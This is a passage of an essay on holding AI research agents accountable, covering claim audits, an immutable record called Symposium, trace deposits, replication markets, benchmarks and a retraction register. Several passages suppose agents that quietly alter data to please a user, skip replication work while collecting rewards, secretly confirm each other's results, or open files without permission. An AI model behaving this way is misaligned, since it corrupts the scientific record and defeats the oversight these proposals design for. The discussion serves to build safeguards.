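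Internal controls are a company's own procedures, such as rules on who must approve a new model before release. An auditor reviewing them might ask whether a company logs what its agents store and whether anyone reviews the logs, without checking whether the stored claims are true. Financial auditors examine a sample of transactions as well as the procedure for approving payments. AI auditors could similarly check a sample of stored claims, but the reported commitments don't require them to.

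Even a thorough audit would cover only some research systems. The standards could cover the records behind Science One or the search that found ART, because Google and Anthropic have signed. The audits wouldn't cover Kosmos's world model, even if it ran on a model from one of the six companies, because Edison and the universities haven't signed.

The deadlines are promises, so a company that misses one doesn't break the law. The auditors may also depend on the companies they audit, which hire them. An auditor who needs AI to read millions of lines of logs will probably use a model from one of the six companies, perhaps the client's own. That model may miss the same mistakes as the agents whose logs it reads, and Kohli's results suggest that switching to another company's model would help very little.

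### Symposium's permanent record

A research group can keep an auditable record without a law requiring it. *Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) describes a system that works like a private scientific literature for a laboratory or company. Agents and people publish datasets, analyses and arguments to a shared record. Each item carries its publisher's name and a date, and no one can alter it after publication. The record contains no official view of what is true, so two agents that disagree about a protein can both publish their arguments.

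An agent can cite something as evidence only if its publisher declared it usable as evidence. Messages and plans never qualify, so an agent couldn't support a claim with another agent's passing remark about "the known decline of P". An agent may cite the main claim of an earlier argument, so one result can still pass through several arguments and look like more evidence than it is, but a reader can follow the citations back and see that they all lead to a single source, notebook 14.

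To make an argument, an agent divides its claim into smaller assertions and states where each one applies. Every assertion must rest on evidence, other assertions or an explicit assumption. For any piece of evidence, the agent can also state what result would have counted against the assertion. Finally, it gives a verdict and states the decision the argument should inform.

Pratt illustrates this with an example that AI agents wrote using invented data. An agent has to decide whether a line of lung cancer cells called A549 is suitable for a pilot experiment. This requires that the cells need the gene *MYC* to grow and that the laboratory's gene editing removes the MYC protein:

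- For the removal, the agent cites a protein measurement and an RNA measurement. It notes that the two aren't independent, because a successful edit lowers both.
- For the cells' need for *MYC*, it cites another agent's reading of a study of four other lung cancer lines, and openly assumes that A549 is no exception.

The agent concludes that this is enough for the pilot, which would take two weeks of one person's time and use a plate of cells, but not for the full experiment, which would take about three months of work. Anyone who later considers the full experiment can see that nobody has tested whether A549 needs *MYC*. A memory store that kept only "A549 depends on *MYC*" would have lost the fact that this was untested.

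To correct an item, its publisher adds a new one that names the old one and explains the change. The old item stays, so readers can see what others relied on at the time. But citations point only to earlier items. If a laboratory replaces the result table from notebook 14, the arguments that cite the old table don't change. Someone has to find them by searching for the old table's name, then repeat the search for the arguments that cite those arguments. Pratt's implementation includes a search index for this, but the record doesn't trigger the search.

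Pratt provides working software but hasn't yet tested whether the record helps anyone find errors. The software can reject a missing field or a citation to undeclared evidence, but it can't assess whether a reason is good, and Pratt leaves that to the people and agents who use the record. One of Pratt's worries is that an agent might quietly alter data because it knows the user's doctorate depends on the result. Such an agent could fill in every field convincingly, and a permanent record would preserve the altered data.

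### Depositing traces with papers

Journals could make authors deposit the records behind any paper that agents helped to produce. Mo notes that no major journal requires this. She wants researchers to archive all prompts, outputs, timestamps and settings, and to state in the paper which model version they used and which parts nobody can reproduce. Reviewers could then compare the paper with the archive, and the journal could reject or retract a paper that its archive contradicts.

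Storage would be a small part of the cost. Even at 10 gigabytes per paper, a thousand archives would fit on one large hard drive. The larger costs would be removing private data and paying someone to examine the rest. A journal would be tempted to have a language model examine it instead, which brings back the problem of checkers that make the same mistakes as the agents.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection, because an archive may contain patient data or a company's unpublished ideas. A possible answer comes from drug regulation, where inspectors routinely read confidential records without publishing them. Authors could deposit a sealed copy of the archive when they submit the paper, and the journal could open it to a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, but the authors couldn't edit the deposited files after someone raised a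 doubt.

Authors could also choose which run to deposit. If only one of ten runs gave a significant result, the archive of that run wouldn't show that the other nine took place. Medical researchers have a similar problem with unpublished trials, and many now have to register a trial before it begins. Registering each agent run in advance would reveal missing runs, as long as the developer or the computing provider could confirm how many took place.

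### Paying agents to replicate

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose markets in which people and AI agents trade scientific resources and earn credit for their contributions. They argue that tests will remain expensive, so someone has to decide which ones are worth paying for, and they cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one new drug to market. Their markets would also put a price on negative results and track who is accountable and liable. Scientists get little credit for repeating someone else's experiment, but a market of this kind could pay agents to replicate important claims. Its records would show who tested each claim and who paid for the test.

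The main objection is that agents could collect the reward without doing the work. Suppose a replication costs 10 credits, and the market pays 15 if the agent's verdict later proves correct. An agent that runs every replication and always gets the right answer earns 5 credits per claim. If four fifths of claims are true, an agent that confirms every claim without testing any earns an average of 12.

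The market could make this unprofitable by checking a random 10% of replications and fining agents that skipped the work. The fine would have to be more than 70 credits, because at 70 skipping the work would earn an average of 12 − 0.1 × 70 = 5 credits, the same as doing it. Whoever runs the agent would have to pay the fine. The checks would also have to be hard to fool. Tomašev and colleagues warn that autonomous agents are good at finding exploits and that groups of agents may secretly cooperate. For example, two agents could agree to confirm each other's results.

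### Benchmarks that scientists help to set

Ai2 concluded from its interviews that scientists should help define the practices that developers test research agents on. One proposed test would check whether a coding agent opens files it has no permission to use. Another would compare an agent's data processing with an established human workflow. This comparison might catch the mistake in notebook 14 if the human workflow handled missing values correctly.

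A developer could train an agent to do well on a public benchmark without making it more careful elsewhere. Scientists could guard against this by keeping some test cases secret, including from Ai2, which would also use the benchmark on its own systems. A good score would still be evidence about an agent in general, so it wouldn't replace checking a particular claim. Failing would have no formal consequence unless journals, funders or customers required a pass.

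### A register of withdrawn claims

Even a system that handles its own retractions well can't correct copies of a claim stored in other systems. Research on agent memory has paid relatively little attention to such problems. In a survey of 435 works, Ding and colleagues found more research on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing, recovering or deleting it.

Scientists already have a public database of retracted papers, which the organisation Crossref maintains with Retraction Watch. It lists whole papers, though, and a paper can contain one false claim among many true ones. A register for single claims could work like this:

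1. The laboratory gives the claim "old mice have 40% less P" a permanent identifier when it publishes the claim.
2. Any system that stores the claim also stores the identifier.
3. When the laboratory discovers the error, it posts a notice that lists which of its claims fail and which still stand.
4. Other systems download new notices every day, and again before any irreversible action.
5. Each system withdraws the claim, reviews whatever depended on it, and logs what it did.

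The register would probably miss many copies. If each system keeps a claim's identifier 80% of the time when it copies the claim, only about 51% of copies still have it after three transfers (0.8³). Software would have to copy identifiers automatically, since agents tend to drop them when they summarise.

Confidentiality is easier to protect. A company that asked the register about Protein P would reveal its interest in P, but it could avoid this by downloading the complete list of notices and searching it privately.

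Deciding who may post a notice is harder. Letting anyone withdraw a claim would allow a company to disrupt a competitor's research with false notices, but a publisher with sole control might never admit an error if it had money at stake. The register could let outsiders mark a claim as disputed. Other systems would then have to recheck the claim before using it again, but would not delete it. Only the publisher, or a journal or regulator that had examined the evidence, could withdraw it.
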